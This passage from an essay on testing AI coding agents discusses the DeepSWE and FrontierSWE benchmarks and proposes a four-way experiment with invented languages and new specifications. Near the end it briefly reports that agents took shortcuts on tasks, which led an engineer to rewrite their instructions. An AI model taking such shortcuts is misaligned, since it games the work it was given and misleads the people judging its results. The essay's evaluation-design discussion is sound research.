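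Agents do much better on single changes, even when no solution has been published. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 tasks in real open-source projects. Its makers wrote the tasks and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so the models are unlikely to have seen them. In a June 2026 copy of the leaderboard (theanonymousone, 2026, *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*), Claude Fable 5 solved 70% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 67%. This is fairly strong evidence that coding agents can succeed without a particular answer to copy. However, each project already had a design, and a solution that fits it may need few new decisions.

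FrontierSWE has much longer tasks. When Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* introduced the first version, agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and failed almost all of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September 2026 version, which has 34 tasks, allows 20 hours for each and runs every model five times in a deliberately simple harness. It gives partial credit and reports the best and worst runs as well as the average, so an agent that gets halfway on every run can be distinguished from one that fully succeeds on half its runs and fails on the rest. One task is to rewrite git, the standard version-control program, in Zig. Git is familiar, but Zig is a fairly uncommon language, so the task is harder to answer from memory than writing a C compiler in Rust.

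### What would count as new work

A stronger test would make both the language and the program unfamiliar. It could use the invented language suggested for testing self-correction, if that language had a working compiler. Agents would use the language to write a large program to a specification that matches no published software, and researchers would judge the program by hidden tests. Comparing the results with those from three easier versions of the task would show what makes it difficult.

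| | Familiar program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar language | A C compiler in Rust | The new specification in Rust |
| Invented language | A C compiler in the invented language | The new specification in the invented language |

If agents did badly only in the invented language, the cause would be a lack of practice in writing it, which people would share. If they did badly only on the new program, even in Rust, that would suggest they had relied on remembering how familiar programs are built. Good results on all four tasks would be very hard to explain as continuation of familiar text, unless "familiar" covers any program made of loops and functions. By that definition, nearly all software written by people is continuation too. Experienced programmers should attempt smaller versions of the same four tasks, so that researchers know how large a drop in performance to expect from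 someone who understands programming.

The specification also has to require some design, because a new program can still be a long list of routine features. The researchers could set a limit on memory or speed that the usual structure can't meet, so that an agent has to find another one. They could check beforehand that a good engineer can meet the limit. They could then issue a series of changes that the agents didn't know about in advance, which would penalise a program built only to pass its first tests.

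In a test of what the agents can do, human help would need the most care. Carlini added tests when he saw new mistakes, and Sumner rewrote instructions when agents took shortcuts. Both were sensible ways to get a working program, but the results then depended partly on the engineers' judgement. The researchers would have to choose the harness, the instructions and any visible tests before the run and keep them unchanged throughout.
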